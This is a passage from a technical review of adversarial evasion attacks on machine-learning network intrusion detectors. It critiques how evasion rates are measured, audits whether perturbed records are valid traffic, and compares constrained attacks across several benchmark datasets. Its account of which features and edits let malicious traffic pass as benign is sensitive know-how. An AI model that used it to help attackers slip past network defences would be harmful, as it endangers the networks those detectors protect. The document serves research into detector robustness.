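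Merzouk writes that there is no clear known justification for why JSMA, which changes a few features, should have the same effect as FGSM and BIM, which change nearly all of them. Reversal would explain it, because any attack that reverses every decision ends at the same detection rate. It would also explain why the detectors with the best detection rates lost the most, as the thesis observes, because the rate after the attack would be 100% minus the rate before. FGSM, BIM and JSMA also succeeded on exactly the same UNSW-NB15 records, which would happen if each attack let through the records that the network had originally caught.

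A default setting in the attack software is a plausible cause. Both studies used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks. Untargeted FGSM needs a label to move each record away from. According to the library's documentation, FGSM uses the model's predictions if the user doesn't supply the true labels. It therefore pushes malicious records that the network caught towards benign, but pushes those the network missed towards malicious, which undoes the mistake. The older library CleverHans has the same default. DeepFool needs no label, but it also moves each record across the boundary from whichever side it is on, and detection rates under DeepFool in the thesis were within 0.6 points of those under FGSM.

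This default is meant to prevent label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the true label carries a trace of that label, and a model trained on such examples may learn to use that trace. The default does little harm in image recognition, where a misclassified image pushed away from its wrong class will usually land in another wrong class among a thousand, but in a two-class detector the only other class is the correct one.

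This is still an inference, because Merzouk and colleagues write that they computed the gradient with respect to the "original class", which could mean either the true label or the predicted one. Their code is public, so anyone could find out which they used by counting how many of the missed records became detectable.

If the inference is right, the published detection rate understates what the attack can do. An intruder has no reason to perturb a connection that already passes as benign, and leaving those records alone would have brought the detection rate close to zero. A paper could therefore report the same experiment as a 50-point fall in the detection rate, a relative fall of 67%, an evasion rate of 75%, or the evasion of nearly every record the network had caught.

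### Mixing clean and perturbed records

Some researchers add the perturbed records to the ordinary test set and measure the detector on the mixture. The result depends on how many they add. If s is the perturbed share of the malicious records, then

detection rate on the mixture = (1 − s) × rate on clean records + s × rate on perturbed records

Alatawi's fifteen detectors had an average detection rate of 0.87 on clean records and 0.67 on the mixture. This drop understates the effect of the attack because only 47% of the malicious records in the mixture (205,224 of 436,103) were perturbed. If the detectors still caught 87% of the clean ones, the formula gives a detection rate of about 44.5% on the perturbed ones, so about 55.5% evaded detection. If only a tenth of the malicious records had been perturbed, the same evasion rate would have lowered the average detection rate from 0.87 to 0.83.

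Measures that include the benign records make the loss look even smaller. The first and last rows of this table are calculated from the published figures. Macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores.

| Average of 15 detectors | Clean records | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Detection rate, all malicious records | 0.87 | 0.67 |
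| Detection rate, perturbed records only | – | about 0.44 |

This calculation, allowing for rounding, supports the average evasion rate of 0.56 in the body of Alatawi's paper over the 0.41 in its abstract and conclusion. An average evasion rate of 0.41 would require an average detection rate of about 0.74 on the mixture.

The Robustness Index, which Alatawi's paper introduces, provides a second check. It is the mean of balanced accuracy on the mixture, macro F1 on the mixture, and 1 minus the evasion rate. An evasion rate of 0.56 gives (0.79 + 0.80 + (1 − 0.56))/3 = 0.68, which matches the published average. A rate of 0.41 would give 0.73.

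The mistake seems to date back at least to Alatwi's thesis, which contains the same experiment and gives 0.41 in the chapter summary but 0.56 in the text. It lists 0.41 as the success rate of a single attack, ZOO, so that figure may have replaced the average in the summary. Both works also describe the fall in the evasion rate from 0.56 to 0.25 after adversarial training as a reduction of 44.46%, but the reduction is about 55%. The 44.46% is roughly the share of the evasion that remained.

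The index also scores weak detectors too highly, since two of its three parts are computed on the mixture. A detector that labels every clean record correctly and misses every perturbed one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and a macro F1 of 0.80 on this test set, which gives an index of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The missing budget

On the toy flood record, FGSM has an evasion rate of 0% at ε = 0.07 and 100% at ε = 0.08. If two papers each reported one of these rates without stating the perturbation budget ε, readers could not reconcile the results.

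Readers can sometimes work out a perturbation budget that a paper doesn't state. Alatwi's thesis says that the attacks in the transfer experiment used the default parameters of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The documented default budget for FGSM is 0.3, three times what Merzouk and colleagues allowed.

Attacks with no epsilon can be just as hard to compare, because two attacks can produce similar detection rates while changing the input very differently. In Merzouk's thesis, DeepFool lowered the detection rate on NSL-KDD to 26% and the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner lowered it to 23%. The largest change to any feature averaged 0.05 for DeepFool and 0.85 for Carlini-Wagner, which is most of a feature's range. But DeepFool changed all 121 features, while Carlini-Wagner changed fewer than four.

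### What a paper has to report

The field has no agreed standard for any of this. Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, identifies the lack of one for detectors that work on flow records and proposes a framework with formally defined attacker budgets. A combined score such as the Robustness Index doesn't fill the gap, because different results can produce the same score. For one paper's evasion rate to be comparable with another's, both need to give at least the following:

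- **Four counts for the perturbed malicious records:** detected before and after, detected before but missed after, missed before but detected after, and missed both times. Every version of the rate follows from these, and a reversal like the one suspected in Merzouk and colleagues' experiment would be obvious at once. The counts also show how far chance could have affected the result. With 300 records, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about six points either way.
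- **The false alarm rate on unaltered benign records.** Two evasion rates are only comparable at similar false alarm rates. Results for perturbed benign records belong in a separate figure.
- **The labels.** The paper should say which labels count as evasion, whether the attack was targeted, and whether it started from the true labels or from the model's predictions.
- **The size of the change:** epsilon together with the scaling method, or the average and largest distances if the attack has no epsilon. The paper also has to say which features the attack could change and whether it clipped them to their valid range.
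- **The effort:** the number of steps or queries, and the name and version of the attack software, since "default parameters" means nothing without them.

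## Audits of the perturbed records

The evasion rates reported so far may include records that no real connection could have produced. A few researchers have checked how many of the perturbed records are impossible, and their results range from about 1% to 100%, depending on the attack, the dataset and the test. Rounding removes many of the faults, so it also matters whether a repaired record still evades the detector.

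### Four tests on NSL-KDD

Merzouk and colleagues' experiment, in which FGSM and JSMA both cut the detection rate from 75.11% to 24.88%, was part of an audit of this kind. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on NSL-KDD and attacked it with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, mostly at default settings. FGSM had a budget of 0.1, BIM took 100 steps of 0.001, and JSMA took steps of 0.1 with no limit on the number of features. The toolbox had no L0 version of Carlini-Wagner, so they wrote one. They did not clip any values to the valid range.

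They proposed four signs that a record is invalid:

- **Non-binary values.** A column that can only be 0 or 1, such as `logged_in`, holds something else.
- **Several categories at once.** More than one column of a one-hot group is active, so that a connection uses both telnet and IRC.
- **Out-of-range values.** A feature lies below the smallest or above the largest value in the test set.
- **Broken links between features.** Each value is possible alone, but the combination is not.

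The audit counted failures of the first three tests. It couldn't count broken links between features because nobody had written down the rules that connect them, so the paper includes a map of correlations as a starting point. The range test is somewhat too strict, since a connection slightly longer than any in the test set would fail it.

Every FGSM, BIM and DeepFool record failed all three counted tests. One FGSM record had a `logged_in` value of −0.1, a telnet value of 0.1, and a `same_srv_rate` of 1.1, which would mean 110% of recent connections went to the same service.

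FGSM was certain to produce this result because a change of 0.1 can never take a binary column from 0 to 1. Nearly 90 of the 120 columns in encoded NSL-KDD are binary, and an invalid value in any one of them makes the record fail. The 100% figure therefore results from applying an image attack to one-hot encoded data, and would be the same for a fragile detector and a robust one.

The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner changed about 14 features per record and never mixed categories, but it set `logged_in` to 1.84 in one record and `same_srv_rate` to 2.31. Carlini and Wagner's tanh formula keeps values within their limits, so the software must have applied the limits incorrectly. The L0 version gave one record a telnet value of 1.81.

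JSMA looked the most suitable for network data. It changed 2.08 features on average and never more than four, and only 0.01% of its records had a value out of range. But 67.29% had a non-binary value and 67.27% belonged to more than one category. These are probably the same records, since the percentages are so close and a single change can cause both errors. For example, adding 0.1 to the IRC column of a telnet connection creates both a non-binary value and a second category.

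### The same tests on newer traffic

Merzouk's thesis includes an extended version of the audit, first published in *Annals of Telecommunications* in 2022. This version adds UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, whose records follow the standard NetFlow format and have only 35 columns after encoding. The table gives the percentage of perturbed records that failed each test, in the order NSL-KDD / UNSW-NB15 / CIDDS-001.

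| Attack | Non-binary value | Several categories | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM and DeepFool | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100 / 100 / 99.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99.4 / 99.6 / 99.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 75.5 / 93.4 / 99.8 | 28.3 / 48.8 / 0.2 | 73.7 / 93.2 / 99.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 58.0 / 15.2 / 99.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.5 | 70.3 / 32.8 / 0.4 |
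| JSMA | 31.9 / 68.3 / 0.7 | 31.0 / 68.3 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 6.5 / 0.0 |

Some of the out-of-range values are impossible in real traffic. DeepFool produced an NSL-KDD connection in which the server sent −200 MB. FGSM produced a CIDDS-001 connection that lasted −22 seconds. The L0 version of Carlini-Wagner set a time-to-live value in UNSW-NB15 to 474, but that packet field has eight bits, so it can't exceed 255.

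The share of invalid records an attack produces can vary widely. On NSL-KDD, JSMA's share of non-binary records was 67% in 2020 and 32% in 2022, while the share of records in which the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner mixed categories rose from at most 0.8% to 28%. The dataset was the same and the networks had similar designs, so a new training run or a change in settings can apparently change these figures substantially.

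JSMA's results on CIDDS-001 are the best evidence that evasion doesn't depend on such faults. At most 1.4% of the records it perturbed failed any of the three tests, and the network detected 0.47% of all the perturbed records, so more than 98% passed the tests and evaded the detector. JSMA changed two columns on average, with a largest change of about 0.1.

But these records may still contain inconsistencies between related features, which the tests don't check. The thesis reports how often each attack changed each UNSW-NB15 feature. One of the features JSMA changed most often was `synack`, the time between a client's opening packet and the server's reply, which it changed in 45% of records. UNSW-NB15 defines `tcprtt` as the sum of `synack` and `ackdat`, but JSMA almost never changed `tcprtt` or `ackdat`, so the sum is wrong in nearly half the records. Some of these records probably failed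 one of the tests for another reason, but a record with no other fault would have passed.

### How widespread the problem was by 2021

Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, reviewed 61 studies from a September 2021 search. They concluded that most ignored the constraints on network features, and that the field had no formal criteria for a valid record. FGSM was the most used standard attack, at 17% of uses, followed by BIM and DeepFool at 8% each. All the records produced by these three attacks had failed the 2020 audit, although some of the reviewed studies that used them may have clipped or rounded their results.

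Alatwi and Morisset's review is weaker as independent confirmation because they did not test any records themselves, and their examples of invalid values, such as FGSM adding 0.1 to a binary feature, closely match those of Merzouk and colleagues. They did notice that IDSGAN, a generative attack on NSL-KDD, altered two of the features that make an attack work, although it was supposed to leave those features unchanged.

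Their own requirements include the four tests and others. The perturbation must be limited to features that an attacker can change, and the altered traffic must still carry out the original attack. For example, a flood slowed to one connection an hour is valid traffic, but it no longer overwhelms its target.

### Does evasion survive rounding?

Clipping and rounding would fix most of the faults in the FGSM records. With a budget of 0.1, rounding returns every binary column to its original value, and clipping brings a `same_srv_rate` of 1.1 back to 1. The repaired record would pass all three counted tests.

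It would also have lost about three-quarters of its changes. If the binary columns have weights of average size, only about a quarter of FGSM's effect on a linear score remains. Whether the record still evades detection depends on how far past the boundary the attack had pushed it. In the toy detector, rounding `logged_in` back to 0 raises the FGSM record's score from −0.3 to −0.1. That record still evades detection, but DeepFool's does not.

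JSMA's mixed categories can be repaired in two ways. Rounding an IRC value of 0.1 down to 0 undoes the step, and since JSMA stops as soon as the label changes, the detector will probably catch the record again. Setting IRC to 1 and telnet to 0 completes the switch and moves the record further in the direction of JSMA's change. This may evade the detector on NSL-KDD, where IRC connections are overwhelmingly benign, but the attacker would need an attack that works over IRC.

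In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured evasion before and after a repair of this kind. They ran seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, using only malicious records. A filter then converted the binary columns to whole numbers and kept only records that used TCP alone, with a service and connection status possible over TCP. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the records were invalid.

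They also tested the records on other classifiers. The table shows the "severity" before and after the filter, a term they appear to use for the percentage of records that evade detection.

| Target | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.3 → 25.6 | 35.8 → 25.6 | 36.1 → 1.6 | 53.8 → 1.7 |
| Decision tree | 37.0 → 23.3 | 32.8 → 23.3 | 32.6 → 2.3 | 38.0 → 2.4 |
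| Random forest | 41.6 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 | 42.1 → 4.2 | 48.0 → 4.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.4 → 44.1 | 35.3 → 25.8 | 35.8 → 0.8 | 38.4 → 0.9 |
| Convolutional network | 23.8 → 10.0 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 23.2 → 0.1 | 54.4 → 0.2 |

Severity fell in 41 of the 42 tested combinations of target and attack. FGSM and PGD lost nearly all their effect, as expected from the arithmetic of rounding. After filtering, the two had almost the same severity on every target. Their remaining evasions may be malicious records that the target would have missed without any perturbation. JSMA and Carlini-Wagner kept much more of their effect, at least against the older types of classifier.

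As published, the filter accepts only TCP records, so it would reject every UDP and ICMP attack, even unaltered ones, unless Grini and colleagues ran a separate version for other protocols. It also does not check whether byte counts, durations and rates are possible or consistent with one another.

The conversion to whole numbers is unclear too. The text describes rounding to the nearest integer, but the procedure "casts" values to integers, which in most programming languages drops the decimals. A TCP value of 0.9 would become 0 and the record would fail, while 1.1 would become 1 and pass. This could explain why FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool produced no valid records when Grini and colleagues computed the perturbations on a convolutional network. They attribute the result to the robustness of complex models, but if that network's gradient lowered the TCP column in every record, dropping the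 decimals would also make every record invalid.

### Repairing the arithmetic

CIC-IDS2017's machine-learning files have few binary columns to round, but many of their features are calculated from others. Zaro used these relationships to audit the perturbed records from the 2026 experiment on the corrected release, checking eight identities, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. All eight held for every unaltered test record.

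The attacks already clipped values to the range seen in training, rounded whole-number features, and kept each minimum below its mean and each mean below its maximum. But averaged across the identities, 74% to 93% of the perturbed records still broke an identity that involved an altered feature. The share was at least 74% even at the smallest budget, 0.05, which changes a typical feature by 18%.

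The password-guessing connection from the start shows how small changes can make a record inconsistent. It carried 3,343 bytes in 5.19 seconds, or 644.7 bytes per second. If an attack raises both the duration and the rate by 18%, they become 6.12 seconds and 761 bytes per second. Multiplying them gives about 4,650 bytes, but the packet lengths still add up to 3,343.

Zaro then ran the attacks again and recalculated the dependent features after every step. These are the detection rates under SimBA, the query attack, at the largest budget:

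| Detector | Identities ignored | Identities enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Correcting the arithmetic in the perturbed records made almost no difference. Nearly 80% of the attacks still evaded the convolutional network, so the inconsistencies had not caused the evasion. With only five training runs, the experiment could have missed a small effect. At budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the transformer, which looks more like chance than a consistent weakening of the attacks.

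The results differ from those of Grini and colleagues partly because Zaro's attacks left protocol fields and flags unchanged, so they had no gains from mixed categories for a repair to remove. The timing of the repair probably matters too. Grini and colleagues discarded or rounded records after the attack had finished, which shows how many happened to be acceptable. Zaro's attacks worked from a corrected record after every step and could search for another way across the boundary. A low survival rate after a final filter is therefore weak evidence that valid evasions are rare, since the attack never searched for them.

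### Records that pass and are still impossible

Merzouk describes the validity tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, an attack could add 0.1 to the scaled `num_root` value of an NSL-KDD flood record with zero duration, no data and no login. Every binary column would still be 0 or 1, each categorical feature would still have only one value, and `num_root` could be within its range, but the record would describe about 750 administrator actions in a connection that never opened.

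*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) compares attacks on one malicious flow from CIC-IDS2017, with the destination ports one-hot encoded. JSMA assigned the flow to ports 80 and 88 at once, an obvious fault. The paper's own method, designed to keep records realistic, avoided that fault, and the paper describes the resulting flow as valid traffic that a network could carry.

A flow's packet count can be calculated from its duration and either its packet rate or its mean gap between packets, and all three values were published. The original flow lasted 109.0 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which makes nine packets. Its mean gap of 13.6 seconds implies eight gaps, which also makes nine packets. The altered flow lasts 119.0 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, which makes 5.1 packets, but its mean gap of 19.4 seconds implies 7.1. No connection could have produced the altered record,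 because the two counts disagree and neither is a whole number.

Zaro's eight identities would catch some errors of this kind, but Zaro notes that satisfying them doesn't guarantee that a matching sequence of packets exists. Some features the attacks changed, such as the mean packet length over both directions, also depend on the server's replies. An attacker can influence these features only through the packets it sends, and the server may reply differently to those packets.

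## Experiments that restrict what the attacker may change

Restricting the attack itself and measuring evasion again is a more direct test than auditing or repairing the records an unrestricted attack has produced. Some restrictions rule out records that no traffic could produce, such as a UDP connection with TCP flags. Others rule out changes that an attacker can't make, such as altering how many bytes the victim sends back. In some experiments, almost every malicious record still passes as benign under such restrictions, while in others the success rate falls by half or more.

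### Rules inferred from the training data

Sheatsley and colleagues built their attack on NSL-KDD to obey rules inferred from the dataset. They treated the transport protocol as the feature that limits the others. A protocol may appear with a given service, flag or other feature if at least one training record combines the two. On NSL-KDD, this leaves 112 of the encoded columns open to TCP connections, 27 to UDP and 29 to ICMP. Under these rules, the attack kept switching records to the chat protocol IRC.

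The attack, a version of JSMA, checks these rules each time it picks a feature to change. Suppose it starts from a UDP connection that uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and changes the service to FTP. FTP occurs only with TCP in the data, so the attack also changes the protocol to TCP and sets every column that TCP connections don't use to zero. The record now obeys the rules, but it describes a connection to an FTP server instead of a TFTP server.

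Sheatsley and colleagues trained five neural networks on each dataset, giving each network a separate fifth of the training records. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target network, the attack succeeded on 99% or 100% of the records tried against each of the ten networks.

These are true evasion rates, since the attack aimed for the label "benign" and skipped records that already had it. One NSL-KDD network had labelled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious test records benign before any perturbation, so the attack ran on the other 3,884. The evasion attack mostly failed on one type of record, "user to root" intrusions, in which an ordinary user gains administrator privileges. It succeeded on only 3.99% of these, but they are too rare to affect the total much.

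### One set of changes for every record

Sheatsley and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could prepare a perturbation in advance. They counted how often the first attack changed each feature in each direction, then made the most common changes to every record. Six changes were enough on NSL-KDD and nine on UNSW-NB15.

The table shows how often each method's perturbations transferred to models other than the one used to compute them. The ranges cover the five source networks, and the rates include only records that had fooled the source network.

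| Target | NSL-KDD, separate changes | NSL-KDD, same changes | UNSW-NB15, separate changes | UNSW-NB15, same changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other neural networks | 51–93% | 100% | 50–97% | 77–100% |
| Logistic regression | 24–49% | 65–98% | 53–72% | 73–99% |
| Support vector machine | 34–55% | 82–93% | 48–81% | 96–100% |
| Decision tree | 25–41% | 16–50% | 8–29% | 13–29% |
| Nearest neighbours | 17–44% | 19–59% | 25–53% | 30–62% |

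The prepared changes usually transferred better to other networks, probably because the first attack stops as soon as the source network changes its label. The networks also relied heavily on a few features. In some cases, changing three features made a network mislabel more than 80% of the test records.

Sheatsley and colleagues expected network rules to provide some protection but concluded that they "do not appear to add robustness". They based this on a comparison with image classifiers, where any pixel can change independently. The record-by-record attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on handwritten digits and traffic signs, about as often as on network data. Its perturbations transferred much less well between image classifiers, at 2% to 53% for digits and at most 3% for traffic signs.

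That comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. The image networks had 784 and 2,700 inputs, against 123 and 196 for the intrusion detectors, and Sheatsley and colleagues partly attribute the detectors' fragility to their few inputs and lopsided feature values. But the attack succeeded 99% of the time while obeying the rules, so an unrestricted attack could hardly succeed more often. The rules may still have forced the attack to make more or larger changes.

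### Five features chosen at random

The protocol rules don't specify which features an attacker controls. Sheatsley and colleagues argued that researchers can't easily determine which features an attack must leave unchanged, since a denial-of-service attack on one network may look quite different on another, so they froze features at random.

One experiment used a new network trained on the full NSL-KDD training set and the 317 records that the network classified correctly with the most confidence. Each record was attacked under 55,723 different sets of frozen features, which the attacker could not change, for a total of 17.7 million attempts. The success rate began to fall only when the attacker was down to about 12 of the 41 original features. With five, it was still slightly below 50%.

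This is strong evidence that the network's weakness isn't confined to one or two columns. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, because the features they control aren't a random sample. A random set of five features includes the protocol, service or connection status about a third of the time, and an attack that controls `service` can choose any of its 70 values, including IRC. An average over random sets doesn't give the success rate for an attacker who controls only packet sizes and timing.

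### The case that rules do protect

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, although the two papers share a lead author. They found that up to 82% of the perturbed records broke rules learned from the data, and that enforcing those rules raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%. Both figures are maximums across tests that covered phishing as well as network intrusion. The 2022 paper first appeared online in 2020, so the difference isn't simply a later correction of an earlier result.

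The method in the 2021 paper learns rules by starting with every possible rule of a certain form and deleting any that a record in the data breaks. For example, if every record has the same value in the yes-or-no columns "uses TCP" and "has TCP flags", the only rules left for those columns are that flags require TCP and that TCP requires flags. This method can find links between any features, whereas the 2022 rules link each feature only to the protocol.

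Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues then used a logic solver to repair perturbed records that broke the rules. The solver changed features until the record complied or the changes exceeded a set limit. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from repairs that exceeded the limit, and a failed repair doesn't prove that no valid evasion exists nearby. On the other hand, they chose the loosest rules their method could learn, to model the least restricted attacker, so stricter rules might protect the classifier more.

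### Making some features expensive

Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, accounted for some features being harder for an attacker to change than others. On CIC-IDS2017 they froze features of the server's replies and features that combine both directions of traffic, which left 32 of 78 features open to change. On NSL-KDD they froze the binary and categorical columns, which left 30 of 122.

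They gave each remaining feature a weight from 1 to 3. Independent values such as the number of packets sent got 1, values used to calculate other features got 2, and timing and other statistics got 3. Their version of Carlini-Wagner multiplies each change by its weight when it measures distance, so it tends to change the features that are easier to modify.

The attack still achieved success rates of up to 100% by changing fewer than 10% of the features, by less than 0.2 on average on a logarithmic scale.

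Success varied with the type of attack being disguised. Port scans, which test a machine for open services, were the easiest to hide. Floods reached reasonable success rates only when the average change per feature was 0.25, the largest in that comparison. Teuffenbach and colleagues suggest this is because a flood is recognizable mostly by its timing and frequency, the features their method makes hardest to change. These features also make a flood effective.

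In a direct comparison on CIC-IDS2017 floods, the weighted attack succeeded less often than ordinary Carlini-Wagner. When small changes took priority, the success rates were 50.8% for the weighted attack and 55.6% for the ordinary one. When evasion took priority, they were 87.0% and 87.7%. The weighted attack barely changed the timing features in the first case, so avoiding them lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. Both attacks used the same limited selection of features, so these figures don't measure the effect of freezing the others.

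### The same attack with and without restrictions

Later studies compare restricted and unrestricted attacks more directly. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) uses UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Its rules fix the protocol, service and connection state, keep values within range, and preserve calculated and statistical links between features. They are also meant to keep each feature's average and spread close to the original.

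*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attack to features that correlate only weakly with others, 16 on UNSW-NB15 and 30 on CIC-IDS2017. It also passes each record through a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise in steps, pulling the record back towards typical traffic.

In the table, "errors" is the share of records that ended up with a wrong label, and "accuracy lost" is the fall in accuracy as a share of its original value. The figures for Kumar and colleagues are calculated from their results for a network with one hidden layer.

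| Study | Dataset | Attack | Measure | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhussien and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | Carlini-Wagner | Errors | 99.3% | 42.2% |
| Alhussien and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | DeepFool | Errors | 99.99% | Almost 0% |
| Alhussien and colleagues | IoT-23 | DeepFool | Errors | 95.2% | 34.4% |
| Alhussien and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | ZOO, on a decision tree | Errors | 20.4% | 19.5% |
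| Kumar and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | Accuracy lost | 82% | 26% |
| Kumar and colleagues | CIC-IDS2017 | FGSM | Accuracy lost | 94% | 26% |

Grini and colleagues found similar losses on NSL-KDD. Filtering out impossible records cut the severity of most of their attacks against the original target network by between 52% and almost 100%.

How effective a restricted attack remains depends on the target as well as the attack. Alhussien and colleagues' restricted Carlini-Wagner attack still made a deeper network misclassify 66.6% of the records. Its perturbations transferred to a network of similar design about as well as the unrestricted ones did. Neither version transferred well to a deep belief network, a more complex design trained in stages. In most cases the restricted attacks took longer to compute.

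Even with the restrictions, only 75.85% of the Carlini-Wagner records resembled valid traffic by Alhussien and colleagues' own test. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also criticises this shortfall. If the 75.85% figure applies to the run with 42.2% errors, the share of records that were both valid and mislabelled could be from 18% to 42%.

Kumar and colleagues describe their restricted attack as more successful than ordinary FGSM, with "success rates" of 47% and 30% respectively on UNSW-NB15. They calculated both rates after a separate detector had tried to remove the perturbed records. The restricted attack fooled the classifier less often, but its records were harder to filter out. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the restriction from that of the diffusion step, which may undo part of a perturbation as it makes a record look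 more typical.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers apply the rules at different stages. Grini and colleagues used a final filter, while Zaro made corrections at each step. Alhussien and colleagues ran each standard attack first and then forced its output to comply. DeepFool's collapse on UNSW-NB15 therefore shows that its perturbations were fragile, but gives little evidence about whether a valid evasion existed. In Sheatsley and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the attack checked the rules at every step and could keep searching.

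When the size of the changes is limited, restricting which features the attacker may change can lower the success rate, because the attack needs larger changes to the remaining features. FGSM gets the toy flood record past its detector at an ε of just over 0.07 when it can change all four features. It needs an ε of more than 0.13 if the attacker can't log in, and can't lower `serror_rate` because the failed connections are the attack itself. At the usual limit of 0.1, these restrictions reduce its evasion rate from 100% to 0%.

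A connection that never opens can't carry data, so `src_bytes` also has to stay at zero. That leaves only `count`, which the attacker has to lower from 256 connections to 51, a change of 0.4. The flood still evades the detector, but at a fifth of its original rate. The restrictions would therefore appear to give complete protection in an experiment with a budget of 0.1, and none in an experiment with no limit on the size of changes. In 2022, Sheatsley and colleagues limited the number of features changed but not the size of each change, which favours a high success rate.

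Their rules were also looser than a real network's. They allowed a TCP connection to use IRC and to have a high `num_access_files`, because TCP occurs with each somewhere in the training data. An attack could therefore add both to the record of a flood connection that never opened, even though nobody can chat or open files over such a connection. Grini and colleagues make a related criticism, that these rules focus less on links between numerical features such as duration and byte counts. Rules learned from data can also be too strict, since they forbid any legitimate combination missing from the dataset.

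Alhussien and colleagues tested the effect of such rules by adding their own to JSMA on UNSW-NB15. They report that the attack succeeded less often than under Sheatsley and colleagues' rules, and that its adversarial examples transferred less between neural networks but more to some other models. But they attacked a deep belief network, while Sheatsley and colleagues had attacked a plain network, so the rules may not explain all of the difference.

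The studies also disagree about which features the attacker can control. Sheatsley and colleagues let their main attack change the service and protocol, while Alhussien and colleagues froze both. Alhussien and colleagues do list the bytes sent by the destination among the features that can change, and Kumar and colleagues give the shortest packet in the server's replies as an example of a suitable feature. A feature that correlates weakly with others is easier to change without an obvious contradiction, but weak correlation doesn't give the attacker control over it. Teuffenbach and colleagues froze reply features on CIC-IDS2017 and still reported high success rates for port scans.

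Another difficulty is that several of these results count any wrong label, not just malicious records labelled benign. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues measured accuracy in 2021, as did Kumar and colleagues, and the error rates in the table from Alhussien and colleagues include benign records labelled malicious. Carlini-Wagner did about as well when it aimed only to hide malicious records. Against one decision tree, ZOO caused errors on about 20% of all records but succeeded less than 9% of the time when it tried to make malicious records pass as benign.

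None of these experiments sent any traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues call it intractable to work out by hand what traffic would produce a given perturbed record. They suggest that an attacker could instead give the desired values to a traffic generator such as IXIA PerfectStorm, which produced the traffic in UNSW-NB15, but did not try this.

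## What the datasets contribute to the evasion rates

All the attacks described so far used an algorithm to choose their changes. Merzouk instead made one fixed change to malicious UNSW-NB15 records, setting the connection's final state to CON ("connected"). A neural network then classified more than 64% of the altered records as benign. This figure comes from a poisoning study's control run, which used untampered training data.

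Some of those attacks would have evaded the network without the change. The network classified 83% of unaltered records correctly. If 55% of the test records were malicious, as in the file that Merzouk describes, it missed at most about 30% of the malicious records before the change, so the change hid at least another third of them. The network was also weak because it learned from ten participants with only 82 records each, and it may have relied on single columns more than a network trained on the full dataset would.

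The altered records pass two of Merzouk's validity tests because each has exactly one state set. Many may still be impossible, since a flood that never gets a reply can't have the state "connected". The edit changes two scaled columns by their entire range, so FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.1 could never find it, even though the edit is the simplest attack on this network.

The likely explanation, according to Merzouk, is the make-up of the data. Six services, including SSH, DHCP and the chat protocol IRC, each appear in only 4 to 30 attack records, while the others each appear in 423 to 18,299. A model trained on such data learns to treat the services that are rare in attacks as a sign of benign traffic. IRC has the same effect in NSL-KDD, where Sheatsley and colleagues' attack repeatedly changed the service in records to IRC.

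### How an artefact becomes a weakness

Training favours whatever separates the two classes, whether or not it has anything to do with attacking. Suppose a detector has two features. The first, a, is an accident of the test bed that equals 1 in every malicious training record and 0 in every benign one. The second, b, is real evidence of an attack, but its values overlap between the classes. Training might produce this score, with records above 0 labelled malicious:

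z = 6a + b − 3

An attack with a = 1 and b = 0.9 scores 3.9. Setting a to 0 lowers the score to −2.1, and even the strongest possible evidence, b = 1, doesn't raise it above 0. The detector makes no mistakes on unaltered records, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem. With the state CON, the attacker adds a sign of benign traffic instead of removing a sign of an attack.

Even without an artefact, detectors with the same score can differ in how easily they are evaded when the classes lie far apart. If benign records have values up to 0.2 and malicious ones start at 0.8, any threshold in between gives a perfect score. An attack at 0.8 needs a change of just over 0.05 to evade a threshold of 0.75, and just over 0.55 to evade one of 0.25. This may partly explain why Merzouk's TRPO detectors had the same F1 score on UNSW-NB15 but evasion rates from 10% to 90%.

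The classes in these datasets lie far apart. *Pillars of Sand* (Engelen, Flood and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the values of each attack class overlap with those of benign traffic in five datasets, including CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. On a scale where 0 means almost no overlap, nearly every class scored below 0.1, and many scored 0. A network trained to judge whether two records belong to the same class reached 95% accuracy on virtually every class after 200 examples, and passed 99% on the "worms" class in UNSW-NB15 after fewer than 50.

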